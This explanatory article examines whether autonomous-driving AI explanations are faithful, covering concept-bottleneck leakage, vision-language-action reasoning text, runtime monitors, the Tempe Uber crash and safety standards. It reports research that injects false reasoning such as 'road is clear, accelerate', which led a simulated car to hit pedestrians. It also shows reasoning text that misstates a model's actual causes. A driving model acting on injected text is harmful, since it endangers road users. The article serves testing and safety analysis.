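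The driver was right to be cautious, and this is the most valuable of the three findings. Only the check of the configuration confirmed it, because a concept with an F1 score near zero reads low on the display whether or not the planner has taken the cyclist into account. The F1 score would have been enough to warn engineers before anyone drove towards a cyclist.

### What people learned from the display

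Kenny and colleagues showed replays of the three cases to nine Motional drivers and engineers and to 30 people recruited online. Participants chose between two reasons for the car's behaviour, predicted what it would do if something changed, and rated their confidence. They then watched the same video with the concept values shown and answered again.

The reasons improved for eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 non-experts. Participants whose reasons improved also made better predictions. On a score that combines the answer with the confidence in it, the associated gain was 2.0 for experts (p = 0.02) and 9.9 for non-experts (p < 0.001). When an AI model judged written answers instead, the link was similar but was not statistically significant for the experts (p = 0.06).

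The counts of 8 and 27 are less impressive than they look, because even a slight gain in confidence in an already correct answer counted as an improvement. The study also had no control group, and the second viewing displayed a concept that pointed to one of the two reasons. The result shows that people can understand the display, which is necessary but unsurprising.

A second study had a control group. The researchers recorded CW-Net's output on public roads in Las Vegas while a human drove, then recruited 100 people online, of whom 99 passed the attention checks. One group saw the concept values and the other saw the car's speed and steering. After each of 12 clips, the screen went black and participants answered six yes/no questions: four about what the car had perceived, one about why it acted as it did, and one about what it would do if something changed. This procedure follows an established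 test of situational awareness.

The effect size here is Cohen's d, the difference between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Positive values favour the group that saw the concepts.

| Question type | Surprising clips | Unsurprising clips |
|---|---|---|
| What the car takes in | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Why it acts | 1.00 | -0.51 |
| What it would do | 0.61 | -0.14 |

All three gains in surprising clips were significant. The gain on the first type of question is weaker evidence than it appears, because the display partly gives the answer away. A human was also driving the car in the clips, and the researchers had picked moments when the human drove as the planner would have. The concepts had not produced the motion that participants saw, so the study measures how well people use the display, not whether the display is faithful.

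In unsurprising clips, understanding fell by 0.51 with the explanations. Kenny and colleagues conclude that this was no significant harm, but the drop is too large to dismiss. It is not significant after correction for multiple tests, but given the group sizes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from about -0.91 to -0.11. One plausible reason is that a display with many false alarms suggests causes for ordinary behaviour that needs no special explanation. Most driving is ordinary, so the effect needs a larger study.

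### What "causally faithful" guarantees

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the concept values are the only input to the final reward layer. Unlike a model with side outputs, the bottleneck version is built so that no other information can reach the score and overwriting a concept value can change the choice of trajectory.

The guarantee covers the planner's choice, not everything the car does. Tomov writes, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it", but in the cyclist case the emergency system braked without a concept triggering it. The guarantee also applies to the concepts' values and doesn't ensure that their names are accurate. The unit named "approaching stopped vehicle" was trained to match a label, and it may respond to anything the labelled scenarios had in common.

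Concept labels can mislead even when a network reproduces them perfectly. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) describes BDD-OIA as a set of driving images labeled with four actions and 21 concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) found two scenes in it with people crossing the street, but only one was labeled "pedestrian". In the other, a red light was already a reason to stop. A network that learned to omit the pedestrian label when there is a red light would report no pedestrian while people were in front of the car, and an engineer would reasonably conclude that it had not detected them.

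A network trained only to output the correct actions can also confuse concepts that lead to the same action. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) gives the example of a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights, since both mean "stop". The error appears only when the two require different actions. For example, an ambulance in an emergency may pass a red light but must still stop for pedestrians.

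### Information that leaks through a concept

A concept's value can also carry information beyond the concept itself, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the designers of a bottleneck for the toy model label the truck and the indicator but forget the gap. Joint training still rewards good forecasts, so the truck unit might learn to output 0.90 for a truck without a gap and 0.99 for a truck with one. Both values round to "truck", so concept accuracy is perfect. The second part can learn to turn 0.90 into a 12 per cent chance of cutting in and 0.99 into 88 per cent.

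An engineer who sees a truck and no gap might now raise the truck unit to 0.99 to confirm that the truck is there. This edit is factually correct, and it moves the forecast from 12 to 88 per cent.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this kind of leakage with mutual information $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. A concept leaks if its predicted value $\hat C_i$ reveals more about the output $Y$ than its true value $C_i$ does:

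$$I(\hat C_i;\, Y) > I(C_i;\, Y)$$

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the standard design allows leakage because training requires each unit to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information. They propose a penalty that pulls each unit towards one fixed value when its concept is present and another when it is absent. In the toy example, this would push 0.90 and 0.99 to the same value.

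On MPI3D, a set of images of a robot arm, every model tested predicted every concept correctly. An ordinary concept bottleneck also got the final answer right in 99.9 per cent of cases. The strongest penalty reduced this to 24.9 per cent, so most of the original accuracy had come from information outside the named concepts, despite the perfect concept scores. On bird photographs, where the concepts describe the task better, the same penalty lowered accuracy only from 77.6 to 73.5 per cent.

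*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a similar penalty and finds that accuracy then rises steadily as people correct more concepts, whereas in ordinary joint models it dips partway through. Another approach limits how many concepts can contribute to a prediction. MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* describes a method that uses at most five concepts per prediction, all taken from features the network has already learned. The method's developers still list leakage as unsolved.

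### Whether some leakage is acceptable

Espinosa Zarlenga objects to removing leakage altogether, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. In one experiment, a bottleneck with only 22 bird concepts and little leakage identified the species correctly 47.6 per cent of the time. Adding 500 unnamed units raised this to 73.3 per cent. Such a model normally learns to ignore corrections to its named concepts, so training included an extra loss that penalises wrong answers when all the named concepts have their true values. Corrections then worked, and the named concepts were about as important as in the model without the extra units.

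This case is strong for sorting birds, where a partial explanation is better than a wrong answer, but weaker for driving. Espinosa Zarlenga considers it legitimate to worry that leakage may encourage shortcuts and make corrections fail in unfamiliar conditions, but sets these worries aside because shortcuts affect all neural networks. For a car, they are the main worry. An unnamed unit could encode that a queue usually means a red light, and correcting the named concepts would not reveal it.

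### Testing for leakage

A low leakage score can also be misleading, because concepts leak nothing if the model's answer does not depend on them. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs and reports the lowest score, 0.002, for one that predicts its answer from the image instead of from its concepts, compared with 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model reaches beyond the best possible result from the true concepts. CW-Net's leakage may be high by this measure. Its labels describe scenarios, and all 146 candidate trajectories belong to the same scenario. If the candidates share that scenario's labels, a perfect concept classifier would give them all the same values, and the reward layer could not choose between them. Yet CW-Net drives almost exactly like the original planner, so its choices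 would have to come from differences in concept values that the labels do not explain. Those differences may be sensible, for example if "approaching stopped vehicle" is higher for candidates that brake, but the published concept scores do not show this.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that could settle the question. The test is to shuffle the concept labels between training examples, so that they no longer describe the inputs, and retrain the model. If the model still gives good answers, it must be passing information through concepts whose names are meaningless. If CW-Net, retrained in this way, still performed within 1 per cent of the original planner, its driving results would not depend on the concepts meaning what their names suggest.

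## Driving models that explain themselves in words

A concept bottleneck can report only the concepts its designers chose in advance. A sentence can express explanations that CW-Net's ten concepts cannot, such as "nudge right because a stopped truck blocks the left side of the lane". Designers add language to driving systems in two ways.

One way to explain a driving model in words is to add a separate module that describes a decision after the driving network has made it. Changing the description from "slowing for a pedestrian" to "slowing for a red light" would not change the path. The other way is to use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes in camera images, writes reasoning text and then outputs a trajectory. The part that computes the path takes the text as input, so the text may influence the path, but this is not guaranteed.

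*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) classifies natural-language explanations as intrinsic rather than post hoc. That label fits a vision-language-action (VLA) model only if the path it plans depends on the text it generates, and it does not fit explanations generated by a separate module.

### From captioned videos to reasoning text

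Early training data came from driving videos with written explanations. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the VLA of that name, describes a progression from BDD-X (2018), a small set of human-written explanations, to larger sets such as LingoQA and DriveLM, which contain questions about a scene. DriveLM's questions cover perception, prediction and planning. By 2024, models such as Waymo's EMMA could write a rationale before giving a path.

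NVIDIA found that many of these explanations explained little. Some gave "sunny weather" as a cause or only advised caution. The annotators had watched the whole clip, so other explanations cited events that the driver could not yet have seen.

Its own data set, Chain of Causation, has 700,000 video segments. Annotators first watch the two seconds before a decision and mark what might have influenced it. They then watch the next six seconds, choose at most one speed decision from a list of seven (such as "yield") and one steering decision from a list of eight (such as "lane change"), and write a short explanation using only the causes they marked earlier. People labelled or checked about a tenth of the data, and AI models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest. GPT-5 also graded the causal links and scored them more than twice as high as those in free-form explanations.

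### How Alpamayo-R1 gets from images to a path

1. An encoder turns each image from two front cameras into 160 tokens, the units that a language model processes.
2. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason reads these tokens and the car's recent motion, then writes about 40 tokens of reasoning.
3. A separate decoder starts with random values for acceleration and curvature at 64 moments, a tenth of a second apart, and corrects them in five to ten steps.
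4. A motion equation converts the result into positions.

If $u_t$ is the list of accelerations and curvatures at stage $t$ of the correction, each step of size $\delta$ is:

$$u_{t+\delta} = u_t + \delta\, v(u_t,\, o,\, c)$$

Here $v$ is the correction the decoder computes, $o$ is the images and past motion, and $c$ is the text. Because $v$ depends on $o$ as well as $c$, the text is not a bottleneck. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the same connection in more detail: every layer of the decoder can read what the matching layer of the language model stored about the images, the past motion and the text.

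NVIDIA first trained the model to imitate the labelled explanations and recorded paths, then used reinforcement learning with up to three rewards. For the first, another AI model grades the reasoning from 0 to 5 against the reference explanation. For the second, software converts the path into basic movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended manoeuvre from the reasoning. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. The third scores the path itself, including any collisions.

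| Training | Reasoning grade | Text and path agree | Path error (ADE, m) | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 | 6.9 |
| + reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 | 5.8 |
| + reasoning and agreement rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 | 6.2 |
| + all three rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 | 3.7 |

Rewarding only the reasoning made the text much better but reduced its agreement with the path. Someone who read only the explanations would have preferred the model in the second row, although its text and path disagreed in nearly half of cases.

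### What the text adds to driving

NVIDIA also compared models that output only a path with models that first output basic movements or reasoning text. It fine-tuned all of them on the same data. The table gives the minADE over six seconds, in metres.

| Model size and test | Path only | Movements first | Text first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, no route given | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
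| 0.5 billion, route given | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| 0.5 billion, route given, difficult scenes | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |
| 3 billion, no route given | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |

In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11 per cent of runs with text and 17 per cent of runs without it. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

These gains do not show that the text influences the driving, since a side output can also improve training, as it did for the bird photographs. In *Driving Style Recognition Like an Expert Using Semantic Privileged Information* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), written descriptions of driving improve the training even of a classifier that produces no text and, once trained, runs on sensor data alone.

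### Does the text cause the trajectory?

To find out, researchers keep the images fixed, replace the text and measure how far the path moves.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found that reasoning text had almost no effect on how well a model planned a car's path. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on about 50,000 examples from nuPlan and scored the planned paths over three seconds. The model scored 92.56 with reasoning text, 92.58 without it, and 92.92 with neither the text nor images. Without the car's speed, past positions and route, it scored only 54.56. Replacing the decision in the reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene hardly changed the score (92.39).

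The result for the model without images also shows a weakness of the test. As in the blank-image test of VAD, continuing the current motion was usually good enough, so the model had little need to learn to use its text. The score can also stay the same when the path changes.

Another of their tests avoids both problems. They mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded history, so a car that had moved left appeared to have moved right. In every sample they inspected, the text still correctly justified going in one direction while the path went in the other.

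Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measured the path directly in four released models. A network can react to any change of wording, so they also had each text paraphrased and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. If $D$ is the average distance between two paths, the effect of an edit $T$ is:

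$$\Delta_T = D(\tau_T,\, \tau_{own}) - D(\tau_{para},\, \tau_{own})$$

Here $\tau_{own}$ is the path with the model's own text, $\tau_T$ the path with the edited text and $\tau_{para}$ the path with the paraphrase. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the effect of blanking the cameras. All values are in metres.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten to a different one | Cameras blanked |
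|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.02 | -0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION need some text in the usual place, but its meaning matters much less. Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA's 2026 successor to R1, does respond to meaning, but even changing the decision stated in its text moves its path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras. Deleting the text has no more effect than rewording it. Correct text apparently adds little to what the decoder already gets from the images, but false text can still divert the car.

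Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about ORION and Alpamayo-1.5 using a different method in *VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber. They ran the models in the driving simulator CARLA and replaced the reasoning at every step. As a control, they reinserted each model's own text, which changed nothing.

One of ORION's texts about braking shortened the model's predicted path by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated shortened it by 0.85 metres. ORION's text therefore affects the path, but not through its meaning.

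On an empty road, Alpamayo-1.5 braked in response to a text about a car ahead, and after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20.1 metres less than normal. On another empty road, the model got stuck in all four trials while writing about speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When the researchers inserted a text with an instruction to accelerate, it completed the route every time.

They then placed real obstacles on the road and inserted the text "road is clear, accelerate". The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it still stopped for a parked car that filled the lane. With its own text, it always stopped for the pedestrians.

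These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road. NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on real recordings rather than artificial images like CARLA's, so the text may influence them more than usual in CARLA. The effects were three to five times weaker in the released Alpamayo-R1, which the researchers attribute to its lack of reinforcement learning. But Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, which could also explain the difference.

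*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this. In its test, Alpamayo-1.5 kept the same path when given texts that called for incompatible manoeuvres. However, the test covered only one scene, and the parked-car trials show that a clear enough image can outweigh the text.

Their main result is that a model's accuracy on 7,285 questions about causes in traffic was barely correlated with the accuracy of its paths (−0.1 across 13 models). With so few models, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5. Comparing models also cannot show whether a model's text affects its path.

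### When the stated manoeuvre matches the path

A simpler test is whether the car does what its text announces. For every case in which the text announced a move to the left or right, Manalu and colleagues checked which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched the text in 187 of 202 cases on one data set and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155 cases, about what a coin toss would give.

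By this measure AutoVLA looks faithful and Alpamayo-1.5 does not, although the edits showed that Alpamayo-1.5 responds more than AutoVLA to the meaning of its text. ORION shows the same contrast in Nguyen and colleagues' study, where its text and its changes of speed agreed in 74 to 100 per cent of cases. AutoVLA's text and path may agree because the driving instruction it also receives determines both.

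The figure for Alpamayo-1.5 may also be too harsh. The model's texts often announce a "nudge", a small shift within the lane. On a road that bends right, a car that nudges left still ends up to the right. The endpoint is therefore a better measure for turns than for nudges. NVIDIA's agreement score avoids this problem because it is based on the movements along the way.

The reasons given in a model's text need a separate test. Manalu and colleagues used an image editor to remove the object given as the reason, then ran the model again. The new texts never mentioned the removed object, which is evidence that the texts depend on the images. But the path did not always change when the text did. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right for a stopped truck to nudging left for another vehicle, while the path stayed nearly the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often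 this happened.

### Why fluent text can be unfaithful

Much of this comes from the training data. Annotators describe the probable reasons for a human driver's actions, without knowing anything about the network that will learn from their sentences. A model that imitates them perfectly would write what an observer finds plausible, regardless of how it produced its path. Training by imitation also rewards correct text and a correct path separately, so a model can get both right without connecting them.

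The most direct remedy is to reward a model when its text and path agree, as NVIDIA did. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists later systems with similar rewards, including WorkDrive, a model for roadworks. But AutoVLA's results suggest that a model can get such a reward by computing text and path from the same features.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) proposes a stricter reward. The model earns it only if its path is more probable given its own text than given a text that implies another manoeuvre, so the path has to depend on the text.

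Making the car's path depend on the text creates what Nguyen and colleagues call a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. If the text controls the path, the car stops for a speed bump that the model invented. Otherwise the car can ignore the invention, but the text no longer explains what the car does. Current models do face this trade-off, but a designer could soften it by letting the text make the car more cautious but never less. That would have prevented the collisions with pedestrians but not the needless stops.

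Another approach ties the words to the network's internal states. Hint-AD, a system from 2024, generates its descriptions from the driving network's intermediate outputs for perception, prediction and planning, instead of from the images alone. If the network misses a cyclist, a description based on its detections should leave the cyclist out, whereas a captioning module that processes the images separately might include one. This makes the text a better report of what the network detected, although it is still a side output.

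*Counterfactual VLA* (2025) describes a model that lists its intended movements, writes a critique of them, and revises the list before computing a path. An engineer can compare the original and revised lists to see whether the critique changed anything, which is impossible if the model writes its text before stating a plan.

### A sentence or a behaviour mode

A sentence can give a reason and mention things outside a predefined list, such as a police officer waving traffic through, which a behaviour mode cannot. But a prediction model can output several modes for each road user. The text of a VLA usually describes one decision by the car itself and mentions other road users only if they seem relevant to that decision.

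A model can get part of the accuracy gain without writing sentences. In NVIDIA's difficult scenes, outputting basic movements first gave about half the improvement that text did (0.066 metres compared with 0.126). With the larger model it gave about 70 per cent, but with the small model and no route it made the path slightly worse.

Generating sentences is also slow. Alpamayo-R1 needs 99 milliseconds per decision, 70 of them for the text, while the version without text needs 29. A car at 50 km/h travels about a metre in those 70 milliseconds. NVIDIA gives 100 milliseconds as the typical limit for driving, which leaves no time for longer explanations.

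Some newer models therefore replace the sentences. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) uses two to six tokens that each stand for a driving intention, similar to a short series of behaviour modes. Generating these tokens would take 4 to 11 milliseconds at Alpamayo-R1's speed. *DynVLA* (2026) uses learned codes for how the scene will change. The model in *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) generates an image of the near future before it writes its reasoning.

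*Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that reasons by alternating between possible actions and learned codes for their outcomes, and reports that this makes planning faster and more accurate than reasoning in text. An engineer could draw the actions as paths, but the outcome codes have no names. If this approach continues to outperform text, the best driving models may become harder to interpret.

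Modes are easier to check automatically than sentences, because software can compare "change left" with a path by a fixed rule but has to interpret a sentence first. NVIDIA's agreement reward reduces the sentence to a manoeuvre and gives no credit if that fails. Nguyen and colleagues had three language models vote on each text. The votes matched human readings almost perfectly, but the researchers still had to accept several meanings of "maintain speed", which can mean accelerating when the car is moving slowly.

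Neither method checks the reason, so a car that stops for the wrong reason passes both. Checking the reason requires editing the images, as Manalu and colleagues did, which is feasible for recordings but hardly feasible in a moving car.

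## What safety engineering does with readable intermediate outputs

Safety engineers can use an intermediate output without knowing how the network arrived at it. If a predictor outputs "keep lane" for a car that is already crossing the line, simple software can detect the contradiction.

Kuznietsov and colleagues reviewed 84 papers on explainable AI for safe driving and found five ways of using readable outputs. The examples in the table are illustrative.

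| Group | Role of the readable part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable design | It makes the decision itself | Decision trees that predict a car's exit |
| Surrogate model | It imitates a black box | A small tree fitted to a planner's choices |
| Interpretable monitoring | It checks a black box during the drive | A rule that compares planned braking with the distance to a crossing |
| Auxiliary explanation | The network outputs it along with its result | Behaviour modes shown with the predicted paths |
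| Interpretable validation | It controls the other road users in a test | Simulated cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model |

Only five papers dealt with validation. Behaviour modes belong in the fourth group, but engineers also need them for other tasks, because a monitor or a test must have something to check.

### Finding the part that failed

Suppose a test car pulls out of a side road in front of a cyclist, and the safety driver has to brake. An engineer can replay the recording and correct one intermediate output at a time. She first replaces the detected objects with hand-checked ones and reruns the rest of the software. If the car now waits, the fault was in perception. If it still pulls out, she also replaces the forecast with the path the cyclist actually took. If the car then waits, the fault was in prediction. If it doesn't, the fault was in the planner or in the connection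 between the parts. In the CW-Net test car, for example, nobody had configured the planner to receive cyclists.

The second replacement sets a slightly unfair standard, since no forecast could be as good as the true future. A better substitute is a forecast that a good predictor could have made at the time, such as a 70 per cent chance of riding straight on and a 30 per cent chance of turning off.

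Sometimes a mistake comes from the combined errors of several parts. If perception places the cyclist 3 metres too far back and the predictor adds another 4 metres of error, the planner works with an error of 7 metres. With a safety margin of 5 metres, correcting either error would have prevented the mistake. The engineer then has to decide which part takes less work to improve.

### Testing one part at a time

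If a prediction model takes a list of objects as input, testers can write the list themselves and test the model without cameras or a road. For the cut-in example, they could start with a recorded scene that has a slow truck and a gap, and require a cut-in probability of at least 0.5. They could then close the gap and require the probability to fall. The second test works even if nobody knows the correct probability. The toy model passes both, with 0.88 for the open gap and 0.12 for the closed one.

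Separate tests also need fewer cases. If perception, prediction and planning each had 100 situations to handle, testing them separately would take 300 tests, while testing every combination would take a million. This reduction holds only if the parts affect each other solely through the list of objects, and if the lists used in testing contain the errors that real perception makes, which hand-written tracks tend to lack.

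Simulated road users with readable parameters are useful for a similar reason. If a simulated car follows the Intelligent Driver Model with a time gap of 0.8 seconds and the tested car hits it, an engineer can raise the time gap step by step until the cars no longer collide, and so learn how closely another driver can follow before the tested car has a collision.

### Checking the car while it drives

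Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a crossing 25 metres ahead, and its planner outputs the mode "yield to pedestrian". To stop in time, the car must brake at $v^2/2d$, or 2 m/s². If the planned path brakes at only 0.5 m/s², the mode and the path contradict each other, and a monitor can trigger a simpler braking routine. The contradiction doesn't show which one is wrong, but stopping for a pedestrian who isn't there usually does less harm than failing to stop for a real one.

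Traffic rules provide another check. If a neighbouring vehicle is in a lane marked for left turns only and the predictor gives "straight on" a probability of 0.95, the map may be out of date, the predictor may be wrong, or the driver may be about to break the rule. More caution is sensible in all three cases. Deleting the forecast would be dangerous in the third, because the vehicle would in fact go straight on.

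A monitor can also compare forecasts with what nearby road users then do. One surprise is little evidence of a fault, since a behaviour given a probability of 5 per cent should happen about once in 20 cases. But if such behaviours happen 12 times in 100 independent cases, the probabilities are almost certainly too low, because if they were correct, 12 or more would occur less than 0.5 per cent of the time. This check works better across a fleet than in a single car.

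False alarms limit how strict a monitor can be. One that runs ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks will brake unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. Such a monitor also misses errors that the mode and the path share. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, it may output "proceed" and plan a path that matches, so the monitor will detect no conflict.

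### Preparing for a second behaviour

A planner can prepare for a second mode before knowing whether it will happen. Suppose our car is travelling at 25 m/s, and the car in the next lane is 25 metres ahead, stuck behind a truck at 15 m/s. That car may cut in one second from now. If it does, and our car has kept its speed until then, our car must brake at 5 m/s² to match the other car's speed with 5 metres to spare. If our car has slowed at 1.5 m/s² during that second, braking at 3.4 m/s² is enough. If the other car stays in its lane, our car has lost only 1.5 m/s.

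A contingency plan has a shared first part that suits both predicted behaviours, then a separate branch for each. This requires the predictor to output both behaviours, so if mode collapse makes it omit the second, there is no longer a reason to ease off.

A map of where cars are likely to be could also justify slowing down, even without named modes. But if the map gives only a separate probability for each position and moment, it doesn't show that the uncertainty will soon disappear. The planner can drop the "keep lane" branch once the neighbouring car starts to move sideways, but it can plan for this in advance only if the prediction shows which future positions belong to the same path.

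### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h, with an operator at the wheel to supervise it. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the failure from the car's records.

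Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, that goal was normally to follow the lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

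| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, here and below) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
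| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The two rules explain nearly every row. Each time the software changed Herzberg's class, it discarded the earlier positions it could have used to work out that she was moving sideways. When a class lasted long enough for a track to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, because that was the goal it assumed for a vehicle or bicycle. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, none of the predicted paths made her an obstacle that the car would have to brake for.

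By then it was too late to stop. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, and it still had that distance 2.2 seconds before impact. A correct forecast 2.5 seconds before impact would therefore have been just in time. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software held back its braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of concerns about false alarms. It then sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the force of a collision.

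Investigators could tell from the readable records that the sensors had detected Herzberg early enough, that the classification was unstable, that the prediction rules made that instability dangerous, and that the braking rules used up the last second. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a crash. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). This is a weak test of the repair because Uber already knew the details of the crash.

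Judging by the records, a test in which a pedestrian's label kept changing would have exposed the problem. The software might have passed a test in which the label stayed correct, because it could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk for someone it continually classed as a pedestrian. A monitor that compared the forecast with the planned path would not have raised an alarm, since the two agreed, but one that counted changes of class could have.

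The log doesn't show why the software never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk, but that explains the predicted paths better than the classes. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and the evidence for this came from video rather than the log. Video from inside the car showed that the operator had looked down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving.

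### What an end-to-end log would have shown

An end-to-end model that failed in the same way would have left sensor recordings and a series of planned paths. The paths would have shown that the model did not plan a stop until too late, which investigators could have guessed from the crash. The investigators would not have known whether the network had failed to detect Herzberg, had predicted that she would stay in the next lane, or had predicted her path correctly and still planned to continue.

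Investigators could try to find out by experiment if the company had kept the exact version of the network and all its inputs. They could remove the bicycle from the recording, move Herzberg to a crosswalk or turn night into day, and see in which versions the car brakes. Such experiments can answer questions that Uber's log could not, such as whether the bicycle confused the classifier. But they take much longer than reading a table, and the edited scenes may contain flaws that change the result.

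A side output might have shown "pedestrian" throughout without affecting the car's path, and investigators would then have wrongly ruled out a failure to detect her. Written reasoning from a vision-language-action model would have the same weakness.

Uber could repair its system by changing the rule that discarded an object's tracking history. To repair an end-to-end network, engineers would probably add training examples of people pushing bicycles and retrain it. Retraining can change the car's behaviour in other situations, so they would have to repeat many other tests.

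### What standards and laws require

Uber's driving system reported no sensor or system failures on the Tempe trip. The older car safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions and was not written with learned software in mind. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as built but the function is not good enough, as in Tempe. According to Kuznietsov and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires a measurable acceptance criterion or validation target for each hazard, but does not define these for AI.

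In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which gives guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles, from training data to the argument that a component is safe. Under UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, developers produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Developers choose the design and test methods themselves.

All four standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Readable outputs can serve as evidence under the three newer ones, for example to support a claim that a predictor recognises crossing pedestrians. Developers can also rely on other evidence, such as many test drives.

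Binding international rules for autonomous driving are being introduced. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted two texts under separate treaties. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) dates one of them, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, to 24 June. Countries still have to adopt it into national law. The other, provisionally numbered UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals and was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under a notice issued on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027.

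According to the meeting reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-fail tests. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists six subjects that the draft global regulation covers. They include how the system drives, how it interacts with its users and how the manufacturer tests it, but not the explanation of individual decisions.

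The UN texts include recording requirements. A correction to the draft regulation, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, requires camera images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. In Tempe, that would have covered the whole period from the first detection to impact. But Herzberg became visible in the car's forward video only about 2 seconds before impact, and no video could have shown that the software kept discarding her track. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) shows that the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed wording on "detected objects" for the recorder in February 2026. A record of detected objects would be more useful to investigators than images alone, though they would also need the predicted paths.

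A European Commission regulation requires approval for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles in the European Union. Less automated cars fall under UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, which requires a recorder for events such as activation of the system, requests for the driver to take over and the start of an emergency manoeuvre.

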